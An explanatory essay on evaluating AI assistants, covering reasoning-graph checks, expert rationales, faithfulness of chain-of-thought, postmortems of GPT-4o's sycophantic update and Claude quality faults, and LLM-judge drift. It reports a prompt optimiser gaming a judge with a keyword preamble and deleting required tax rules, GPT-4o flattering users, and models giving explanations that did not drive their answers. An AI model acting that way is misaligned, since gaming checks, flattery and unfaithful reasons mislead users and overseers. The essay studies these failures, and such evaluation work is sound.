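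*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) uses the language model for a narrower task. The method splits a response into statements and treats the question and its facts as the starting point. For each statement, a language model classifies whether earlier statements, singly and in small groups, entail it, imply it more weakly, contradict it or leave it open. The method then discards the open relations and the less useful links, such as weak implications between statements that are far apart, to produce a graph of which statements support which.

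An ordinary program then works backwards from each statement. A statement is "supported" if at least one group of premises supports it and every premise in that group traces back to the starting facts. A statement that has premises but no complete path to the facts is "unsupported", and one with no premises is an "orphan". The method also marks down any statement that conflicts with earlier ones.

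A warranty reply might come out like this:

| Statement | Premises | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The laptop arrived fourteen months ago, the hinge has cracked, and the warranty lasts two years | – | Starting facts |
| 2. The laptop is still under warranty | 1 | Supported |
| 3. This model had a faulty batch of hinges | None | Orphan |
| 4. The crack is therefore a manufacturing defect | 3 | Unsupported |
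| 5. The repair is free | 2 and 4 | Unsupported |

The conclusion may well be true, but the reply hasn't established it, because it introduces the faulty batch without any basis. A judge can miss this kind of gap when it reads a fluent paragraph as a whole.

The method can't detect a false starting fact. If the assistant relies on the old help page with its three-year warranty, and the laptop is thirty months old, the program labels "the laptop is still under warranty" as supported, along with any conclusion that depends on it. Kohli and colleagues say that coherent reasoning from a false premise can pass, because they designed the method to check a response's coherence rather than its truth. The method might help with the corrupted procedures that CARGO mostly missed, since a wrong policy that appears nowhere in the logged context should show up as an orphan.

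To test the method, the researchers collected 40 real cases in children's urology and had a small model recommend the next step for each patient, with reasons. Two physicians labelled the 305 resulting statements. A statement counted as sound only if it was clearly correct and appropriate, so the problematic statements include vague and partly true ones as well as wrong ones.

They combined the share of sound statements accepted (*TPR*) and the share of problematic ones flagged (*TNR*) into a balanced score:

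balanced F1 = 2 × *TPR* × *TNR* / (*TPR* + *TNR*)

| Evaluator | Sound statements accepted | Problematic statements flagged | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B as a direct judge | 96% | 4% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-30B with the graph | 59% | 51% | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as a direct judge | 95% | 21% | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with the graph | 53% | 64% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a direct judge | 90% | 41% | 0.56 |
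| GPT-5.4-mini as a direct judge | 82% | 43% | 0.57 |

The graph greatly improved the balanced scores of the open-weight models, which accepted nearly every statement when they judged directly. But random guessing would score 0.50, so even the best result is modest, and it is nearly the same as GPT-5.4-mini's.

The improved balanced score also doesn't show how many more sound statements were flagged with the graph. The reported rates imply that 160 statements were sound and 145 were problematic. With the graph, GPT-OSS-120B flagged 93 of the problematic statements but also 76 of the sound ones, so only 55% of its flags were right. As a direct judge, it flagged just 38 statements and was right about 30 of them (79%). A hospital might prefer the graph if it wanted to find as many problems as possible, but it would do better with the direct judge if its physicians had time to read only a few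 flagged statements.

Many of the false alarms may come from true statements that the response never derives. With the graph, 38 to 46% of the urology statements were orphans, depending on the model that supplied the links, and only 6 to 10% were unsupported. Physicians rely on a lot of general knowledge that isn't in the patient's notes, and a response can state that knowledge correctly without giving a premise for it.

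In mathematical proofs, which state more of their premises, orphans and unsupported statements were about equally common. On 100 solutions from *Hard2Verify*, the graph again helped weak judges, but the best direct judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 0.72 and the best graph scored 0.68. The method therefore seems most useful when the only available judge is lenient. The evidence for medicine comes from one specialty and one small model's reasoning. The method also relies on a language model to decide which statements support which others.

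### When an expert's rationale is the standard

The best evidence that judges need expert rationales also comes from medicine. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' scores for medical reasoning with human experts' scores. When the judge had an expert's rationale, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on which model wrote the reasoning. Without one, it was between 0.01 and 0.27. A high correlation means that the judge and the experts tended to give high scores to the same responses, but they may still have disagreed about which step was wrong.

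Even with a reference rationale, the comparison may still be unfair. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of work with systems that improve their own prompts, mostly for checking contracts. One language model, the optimiser, rewrites the prompt of a contract-checking agent. The system keeps the new prompt if its test score doesn't fall, so a fault in the scoring can change how the agent works.

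For the compliance tests, each contract clause comes with a human reviewer's decision on whether it breaks the rules, the passage that the reviewer marked and the reviewer's written reason. The system scores the three separately. The agent's decision must match the reviewer's, and an LLM judge must find its reason equivalent to the written one. For the passage, the system divides the number of words that the two selections share by the number that appear in either, and requires at least 0.50:

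overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

All three scores sometimes penalized correct work. If a reviewer marks a provision of 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 18 / 40 = 0.45 and the agent fails. Wahi found that agents often lost points this way for leaving out standard wording, although human readers judged their selections correct.

The written reasons caused a subtler problem when the agent and the reviewer reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Both found that a revenue target clause in one services agreement was invalid. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control whether the target was met, while the reviewer had written that the clause belonged in another type of contract. Both reasons can be right, but the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. Wiegreffe and colleagues had warned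 years earlier that comparison with a single reference is a poor measure when a question has many valid explanations. Wahi lists no mechanical fix for this fault.

The optimiser then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms that made the judge more likely to pass the explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects in contracts. A team that tracked only the reasoning score would have mistaken this for a major improvement.

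A fault in the labels did more damage. The program that loaded the reviewers' decisions labelled a clause compliant whenever its record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment explicitly said that the clause broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, and the agent correctly reported this. The wrong label turned the finding into a false alarm, and the optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Running the tests again would not have exposed the deletion, because it would have improved the agent's score against the same wrong label.

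This failure is a reason not to trust stored answers, but also a reason to store rationales with them. Anyone who compared the reviewer's comment with the label would have seen that they contradicted each other, a comparison they could not have made if the benchmark had stored only the label.

In the same study, Wahi tried to improve a judge that rated 54 collections of code. Four successive changes to its scoring instructions left exact agreement with the reference scores no higher than the original 46.3%, and the last lowered it to 42.6%. Then the team had the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the scoring instructions, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This may be because a judge that scores first writes reasons to justify the score it has already given. Only 15 of the 54 reference scores came directly from people, and a model calibrated on those 15 supplied the rest.

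Wahi lets fixed checks overrule the judge. A program rejects any new prompt that changes too much at once or breaks the required format, even if a language model has approved it. The system also tests each accepted prompt and restores the old one if the pass rate drops. This caught six changes that a language model had approved, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Such checks can't determine whether two differently worded reasons are both valid, so a judge or a person still has to decide that.

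Most of Wahi's test sets have fewer than 20 cases, each result comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. Running an unchanged set again usually moved the result by no more than one case, so the jump to 80.0% is probably not due to chance. The study shows that these faults occur in real systems, but not how common they are.

It would be safer for the laptop maker to turn each rationale into a list of points that any correct explanation must respect, such as the two-year term and the exclusion of falls. The judge can then accept a reply that makes these points in a different order or wording. The team should also track the reasoning score alongside the number of wrong verdicts. If the reasoning score rises sharply but the verdicts don't improve, someone should read the explanations.

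### Whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

An expert's rationale can show that an assistant's explanation is sound, but not that the assistant's answer depended on it. For example, an assistant might cite the correct warranty rule even though it would have agreed with the customer whatever the rule was. Comparing its explanation with the expert's would not reveal this, because the expert's rationale only explains how the warranty applies.

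*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes that information can take from the prompt to the answer, either through the written reasoning or directly. If it takes the direct route, the reasoning may still look sufficient because it leads to the same conclusion, even though the model didn't use it. To tell the routes apart, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

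In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. If the model depends on what it has written, the error should carry through to the answer. With Gemma 2 9B, the error carried through in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between the sets, but further tests with matched errors suggested that task difficulty was the main cause of the differences in these rates.

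On easy questions, then, the written steps may have little effect on the answer. A warranty lookup is probably an easy question for a current assistant, and its explanation could be entirely correct without having determined the verdict. But a model that recovers from a planted error may have noticed and corrected it rather than ignored its own reasoning. Jia and Mu's judge could not reliably distinguish the two. Depending on its instructions, it classed from 4% to 89% of the recoveries it reviewed as ignoring the error. The models were also small and fairly old, and one that had been trained to reason carried fewer errors through to its answer.

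Du and colleagues measured how much each reasoning step changed the probability of the final answer, without editing the reasoning. They gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a planted hint about the answer. At least one step changed that probability by more than ten percentage points in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. The model still wrote out its reasons when given the hint, but in most cases the hint had almost entirely determined the answer before the reasoning began.

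Reading the text was a poor way to find the steps that mattered. On mathematics problems, the best judge without special training reached only about a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. Training helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. Any evaluator that has only the transcript faces this problem, whether it is a live judge or an expert.

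Changing the prompt can reveal causes that nobody would think to look for in the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* describes Gemma 3 27B explaining code that contained a random-number function. The function returned values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. An expert's rationale would have shown that the stated range was wrong and how to calculate the right one, but it could not have shown that the names were responsible.

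Stated reasons aren't worthless as evidence about a model, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations from 18 models helped other models predict their answers to slightly different questions. One question might describe a patient who may have heart disease, and the next a similar patient of another age. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

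normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they achieve a quarter of the possible improvement. The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside reader lacks.

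Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models predicted the next answer wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An ethicist could have found the stated principle respectable, and only the second question showed that the choice wasn't based on it.

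Even in such experiments, the result depends on what the researchers count as honest reporting. In tests with planted hints, a program that searches for any mention of the hint measures something different from a judge that checks whether the model admits relying on it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) puts the share of faithful reasoning at 69.7% to 82.6%, depending on how strict the classifier is, and advises against comparing such figures between papers that use different classifiers.

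Expert rationales can still help a team decide which facts to change when testing the assistant. The expert's rationale for the hinge case includes the delivery date, the two-year term and the absence of a fall, each of which should affect the verdict. The team can copy a live conversation, change the delivery date to thirty months ago and run the assistant several times. If it keeps answering "covered", the date did not determine the verdict, even if the assistant's explanation cited it. If the answer changes, the date mattered, but the assistant may still not have followed the steps it wrote down.

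## What each approach missed in three documented failures

A team that suspects the delivery date matters can change it and run the assistant again, but often nobody knows yet what to suspect. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three periods in which their assistants got worse while the companies were running fixed tests and collecting live signals. The accounts are detailed enough to show roughly why the evaluations missed the problems.

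### A flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update combined many small training changes that engineers had first tested separately. Training rewarded replies that did well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had held back sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, for example by praising a bad plan or feeding someone's anger.

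Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on a handful of candidate versions. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred the replies of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off because it flattered users and prolonged conversations too much. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk, but the release process included no test for it. The company gave the good metrics more weight than a few testers' concerns.

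The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI recovered quickly from HH, but the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default. If the March version counts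 as part of the same failure, the failure lasted more than four months.

### Three server faults in Claude

In August 2025, Claude users began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The earliest was a routing fault that began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how traffic was distributed on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so the bad replies clustered in certain conversations. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

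On 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers caused Claude to produce tokens (words or parts of words) that should almost never have appeared. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors.

A fault in token selection appeared at about the same time. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server discards the unlikely ones before choosing. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method for part of this step, and it sometimes discarded the most likely token. Engineers exposed the problem in late August when they removed a workaround from December 2024 that had hidden it. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools changed the result.

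Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't show the decline users described. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, particularly those users hadn't reported as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

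User complaints are also noisy evidence. In his weblog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) remarks that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. These complaints were justified, and in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. Anthropic removed the fault behind the stray characters on 2 September. It corrected the routing on 4 September, though that fix took until 18 September to reach every platform. It dealt with the token-selection fault on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another.

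### Three changes to Claude Code

The next episode began on 4 March 2026, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

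On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. The change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

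On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 along with an instruction that limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of internal tests had found no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

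Anthropic's tests had detected the loss in quality from the effort setting, and the company judged the gain in speed worth it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), an article on a software news site, is therefore not quite right in saying that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems.

Some users did their own monitoring. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had moved from researching a problem before editing code towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both measures work without a reference answer but need careful interpretation. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, answered a log analysis that put the fall in reasoning depth at about 67% by late February, before any of the three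 changes. He said a display change had removed the reasoning from stored transcripts, which could make it look as though the model had stopped thinking. He also said that the model had set its own thinking length since 9 February. The display change should affect counts of files read and edited less, because it hid only the reasoning.

Outside estimates of the decline varied widely. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec put the drop in code quality at 47%, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%, which came from one evaluation of one prompt change. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Such a small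 difference between two models is weak evidence of whether Claude Code declined in March.

### Coverage, sensitivity and the wrong quantity

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The model's training | Request routing, server configuration and token selection | Default effort, handling of old reasoning, and the prompt |
| What fixed tests showed | Generally good results | No sign of the decline | A slight loss from lower effort; no regression from the prompt until a broader set showed a 3% drop |
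| What live signals showed | Favourable A/B tests, then complaints | Complaints, with a jump on 29 August | Complaints and changes in users' own logs |
| Who noticed first | Some expert testers | Users | Users |
| Time from change to fix | 4 days until the rollback began | 8 to 30 days | 34 days (effort), 15 (reasoning), 4 (prompt) |

Evaluations can miss a fault in three ways. In an error of coverage, no test includes the situation in which the assistant fails, as when a benchmark has no question about detachable keyboards. In an error of sensitivity, the tests include the situation, but the effect is too small to distinguish from chance or the scoring is too coarse to detect it. In the third, the team accurately measures something other than what it needed to know.

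New questions can correct coverage errors, and more trials or finer scoring can correct sensitivity errors. None of these fixes helps when an evaluation measures the wrong quantity. For example, OpenAI would probably have become more confident in HH if it had run its A/B tests on ten times as many users.

The table below classifies the seven faults and gives an estimate of whether either method could have exposed each one. These judgements are inferred from the published accounts.

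| Fault | Kind of error | Annotated benchmark | Automated live metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Coverage in offline tests, wrong quantity in A/B tests | Probably, with questions that invite flattery | Probably, with a judge told to look for it |
| Misrouted requests | Sensitivity, perhaps coverage | Unlikely at first | Yes, if the team compared servers |
| Stray characters | Coverage | Only if it ran on the faulty servers | Yes, with a simple check |
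| Discarded tokens | Sensitivity | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Lower default effort | Wrong quantity | Fixed tests had already shown a loss | Partly |
| Lost reasoning | Coverage | Only with resumed sessions | Yes, from operational data |
| Limit on length | Mainly coverage | Yes, with a broader set of tasks | Possibly |

### Would either method have caught the flattery?

OpenAI could have kept a set of bad business plans, false beliefs and angry messages, each with an expert's account of what an honest reply must include. The rationale for the cereal café might have said that a good reply must point out that people dislike soggy cereal, and HH's answer would have failed that test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so writing such questions would not have required unusual foresight.

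It is less certain that the results would have stopped the launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says the company hadn't run the right tests, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he also asks what those tests would have shown. If OpenAI had compared HH only with the version in use, the difference might have looked modest, because that version was already sycophantic. The rationales would have helped by setting a standard that didn't depend on the previous model.

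Tests for sycophancy can also give unstable results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of GPT-5 from mid-August and early October 2025, both run through the API. The balance of good and bad behaviour reversed between the two dates, while GPT-4o's results stayed about the same. Either GPT-5 or the testing may have changed. A company that ran such a test once, just before a launch, would have little reason to trust a narrow pass.

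The A/B tests used live evidence but favoured the wrong version. OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, all of which can improve when an assistant flatters people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that participants trusted and preferred sycophantic models even though these distorted their judgement. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, so A/B tests that counted the same kind of rating partly measured whether the model had learned what it was trained to do.

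An LLM judge could have scored live replies for unearned praise or agreement with false claims, starting with the March version, weeks before HH. But someone would first have had to decide to measure flattery, and nobody had made that decision for the offline tests either. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up, though people who enjoy having a false belief confirmed may stay satisfied for a long time.

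### Faults that affect a few requests

Like the fall in the pass rate for keyboard questions, the routing fault would have barely moved an overall average. Suppose Claude gives a good reply to 80% of correctly routed requests and 60% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, which is too little to notice. Even if 16% are misrouted, it falls by only 3.2 points. But if the log records which server answered, a team that scores 20,000 conversations a day can compare the 160 that are misrouted at the 0.8% rate with the rest, and the 20-point gap is obvious. Counting the misrouted requests would have been simpler still and would not have needed a judge.

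A benchmark would have shown the fault only if its questions passed through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic says it will now run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests it didn't always do so before. Even with the same routing, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have sent only about eight of 1,000 separate questions to the wrong servers, too few to change the total score noticeably.

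Ground-truth rationales might have helped reveal the mistakes that Claude recovered from. An evaluation that records only whether the finished code works gives a reply with two corrected mistakes the same score as a reply with none. Grading each step would reveal the extra mistakes, as it did for Fan and colleagues. But a judge would have to grade Claude's new replies reliably enough that its own errors didn't hide the increase in mistakes.

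The stray characters were much easier to detect. A few lines of code can count Thai characters in replies to people who wrote in English. Some replies, such as translations, would contain them legitimately, but a sudden rise on 25 August would have been a good reason to check that day's changes. A program can make this count without showing anyone the conversations, so privacy rules needn't have prevented it. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

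Neither evaluation approach seems likely to have caught the discarded tokens. An answer with one slightly strange word may still be correct, and a judge cannot see that the model had given another word a higher probability. A more direct check would run the approximate method and the exact one on the same probabilities and compare the results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. His criticism was reasonable, although a unit test could also have missed a fault that came and went with the number of requests on a server. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method.

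### Faults in the software around the model

An annotated benchmark could have tested for the lost reasoning, but only if someone had thought to pause a task for more than an hour and then resume it. Benchmark tasks usually run from start to finish without a pause, so adding more of them or writing better rationales would not have helped.

The company's own operational data might have exposed this fault sooner. Claude Code stores text that the model has recently processed in a cache, so that the next request costs less. Each time the bug removed reasoning from a session, the stored text no longer matched and the program had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their usage limits so quickly. A chart of cache failures in resumed sessions should have shown an increase on 26 March, without anyone having to judge the model's answers. Code review might also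 have caught the bug. When Anthropic later gave the faulty changes and the surrounding code to Opus 4.7, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

Neither method has a clear advantage in the case of the length limit. InfoQ describes the original evaluations as too narrow to detect a 3% drop. They may have lacked the kinds of task that suffered, which is a problem of coverage, or included too few of them, which is a problem of sensitivity. Coverage was probably the larger problem, since a single evaluation in the broader set showed the drop.

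Even a suitable benchmark needs many trials to detect so small a change. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker, set up in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, which runs 50 fixed coding tasks a day through Claude Code itself. Its threshold for a statistically significant change is 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 tasks and 2.3 for 1,400. The threshold shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so to detect a three-point drop the tracker would need about

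1,400 × (2.3 / 3)² ≈ 820 tasks

or more than 16 days of testing. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four. The company itself could run 820 tasks in an afternoon, before launch, with and without the instruction.

Live scoring would have had plenty of conversations to score, but the new prompt was released on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. If the new model was better, its gains could have hidden the harm from the prompt. Conversations with Opus 4.6 offered a cleaner comparison because that model hadn't changed, although some users with difficult tasks may have switched to Opus 4.7.

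Expert rationales could have been misleading here. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ thought the demand for brevity led Claude to skip rereading its sources and leave out the checks that would have exposed its mistakes. A benchmark that required every step in writing would have penalized those omissions, but also the shorter, equally good replies that Anthropic had wanted from the change. To tell the two apart, the team would have had to check whether the code still worked.

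The lower effort setting required a decision about whether faster answers were worth a loss in quality, more than it required another test. Anthropic knew that answers would get slightly worse and faster, but it misjudged how users would weigh the two. An average over most tasks may also have understated the loss on hard ones, where extra reasoning matters most. Most users left the setting on medium even after Anthropic made it easier to find, which could mean that they preferred medium or that they had never thought about it. Complaints resolved this ambiguity because users said whether they wanted quality or speed.

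### Failures that never become public

The three published failures are a sample biased towards problems that users reported, because companies tend to explain a failure publicly when many customers have already complained about it. A version that fails a benchmark before release causes no incident, and a fault that a live monitor catches within minutes rarely gets a long postmortem. Errors that neither users nor monitors notice are also missing. The cases can therefore show how evaluations fail, but not how often they fail or which method catches more errors.

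*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider but older sample, drawn from Microsoft's internal records of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors also raised more false alerts for the AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain some of the difference.

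The monitors nevertheless detected 61.7% of the AI incidents, many more than the three public cases would suggest. Many of the problems were easier to measure than the quality of an answer. About half of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely involved slow or unavailable services, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor replies or faulty content filters. Users often had to report the invalid output themselves. The records come from one company and cover only reported problems, so they leave out wrong answers that customers believed.

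## Telling a change in the assistant from a change in its users or its judge

OpenAI and Anthropic eventually traced their users' complaints to changes in the assistants. But a live score can also fall when the assistant hasn't changed, because users have started asking harder questions or the team has replaced the judge.

Suppose the laptop maker's assistant answers 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones correctly. In April, 80% of the questions are easy, so its accuracy is

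0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

In May the company launches a complicated trade-in offer, and the easy share drops to 60%. Accuracy falls to

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% = 85%

although the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before.

The team doesn't see these accuracies, only the judge's verdicts. If the judge passes a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, an accuracy of *a* gives

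pass rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly. If its judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the pass rate is 88.5%. If a new judge still passes 95% of right answers but only 15% of wrong ones, the pass rate falls to 87%. The assistant looks worse only because the new judge is more accurate.

If the mix of questions and the judge both change in May, the pass rate drops from 88.5% to 83%, and the team may roll back an assistant that has not gotten worse. A change of judge can also hide a drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls to 85% and the new judge passes about 52% of wrong answers, the pass rate stays at 88.5%.

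### Taking the score apart

The team can separate the causes if it has stored April's answers and recorded each question's type. It first has the new judge rescore April's answers. Those answers haven't changed, so any difference in the scores comes from the judge. It then reweights May's results to match April's mix of 80% easy and 20% hard questions. The new judge passes 91% of May's answers to easy questions and 71% of those to hard ones, so the reweighted pass rate is 0.80 × 91% + 0.20 × 71% = 87%.

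| Answers | Judge | Share of easy questions | Pass rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Old | 80% | 88.5% | – |
| April, scored again | New | 80% | 87.0% | −1.5 points, from the judge |
| May, weighted to April's mix | New | 80% | 87.0% | 0, so no sign of a change in the assistant |
| May, as reported | New | 60% | 83.0% | −4.0 points, from the questions |

The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. Under the old judge, the change in questions would have lowered the score by only 3.25 points, because the score falls less when errors increase if the judge passes more wrong answers.

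Experts should also read the answers where the two judges disagree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 April answers are wrong, and the old judge passed 30 of them while the new judge passes 15. Once experts confirm that the answers failed only by the new judge are wrong, the team can adopt that judge and restate its earlier scores.

Weighting corrects only for differences the team has recorded. If the hard questions become harder, the weighted score falls even if the assistant hasn't changed. Questions about the trade-in offer have no April weight, so the team has to report them separately.

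Scores by question type are useful even when the mix of types is stable. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial sentiment model on 172 groups of examples and found that it did worse on 12 of them, by up to 18%. In simulations in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor that tracked each topic could detect it with the same number of judge calls.

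### What happens when the judge changes

Researchers have measured judge drift by giving different versions of a judge the same work. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) used papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used research proposals. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) mainly had judges choose the better of two answers.

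| Change of judge | Work judged | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 papers | Share rated as acceptable fell by 52 points | Guo |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 papers | Share rated as acceptable fell by 53 points | Guo |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 977 essays | Average mark fell by 133 | Sunkavalli |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 977 essays | Average mark rose by 125 | Sunkavalli |
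| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 220 proposals | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | Zhang and Yang |
| Successive MiniMax M2 releases | Pairs of answers | Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, none of it statistically significant | Yang and colleagues |

Newer judges were often but not always stricter, so a team can't apply a standard correction. It also can't assume that the old judge was right. On Guo's main sample of 24 papers, Opus 4.6 rated 82% as acceptable and Opus 5.5 rated 12%, while human reviewers rated papers acceptable in 31% of their reviews. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't close the gap between them, which was then 79 points.

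To find out why the verdicts differed, Guo removed the scores from the judges' written reviews and had each version rate both sets of criticisms. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer version's lowered the share of papers rated acceptable by 35 percentage points. When the reviews were rewritten in neutral language, the newer version's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed 12. A third model found support in the papers for similar shares of these weaknesses, 83% and 87% respectively. The newer version therefore found more faults and was not just rating the same faults more harshly. Guo plans to compare the ratings with the conference's decisions on 16 December 2026, which should help show whether the older or newer version is closer to human judgement.

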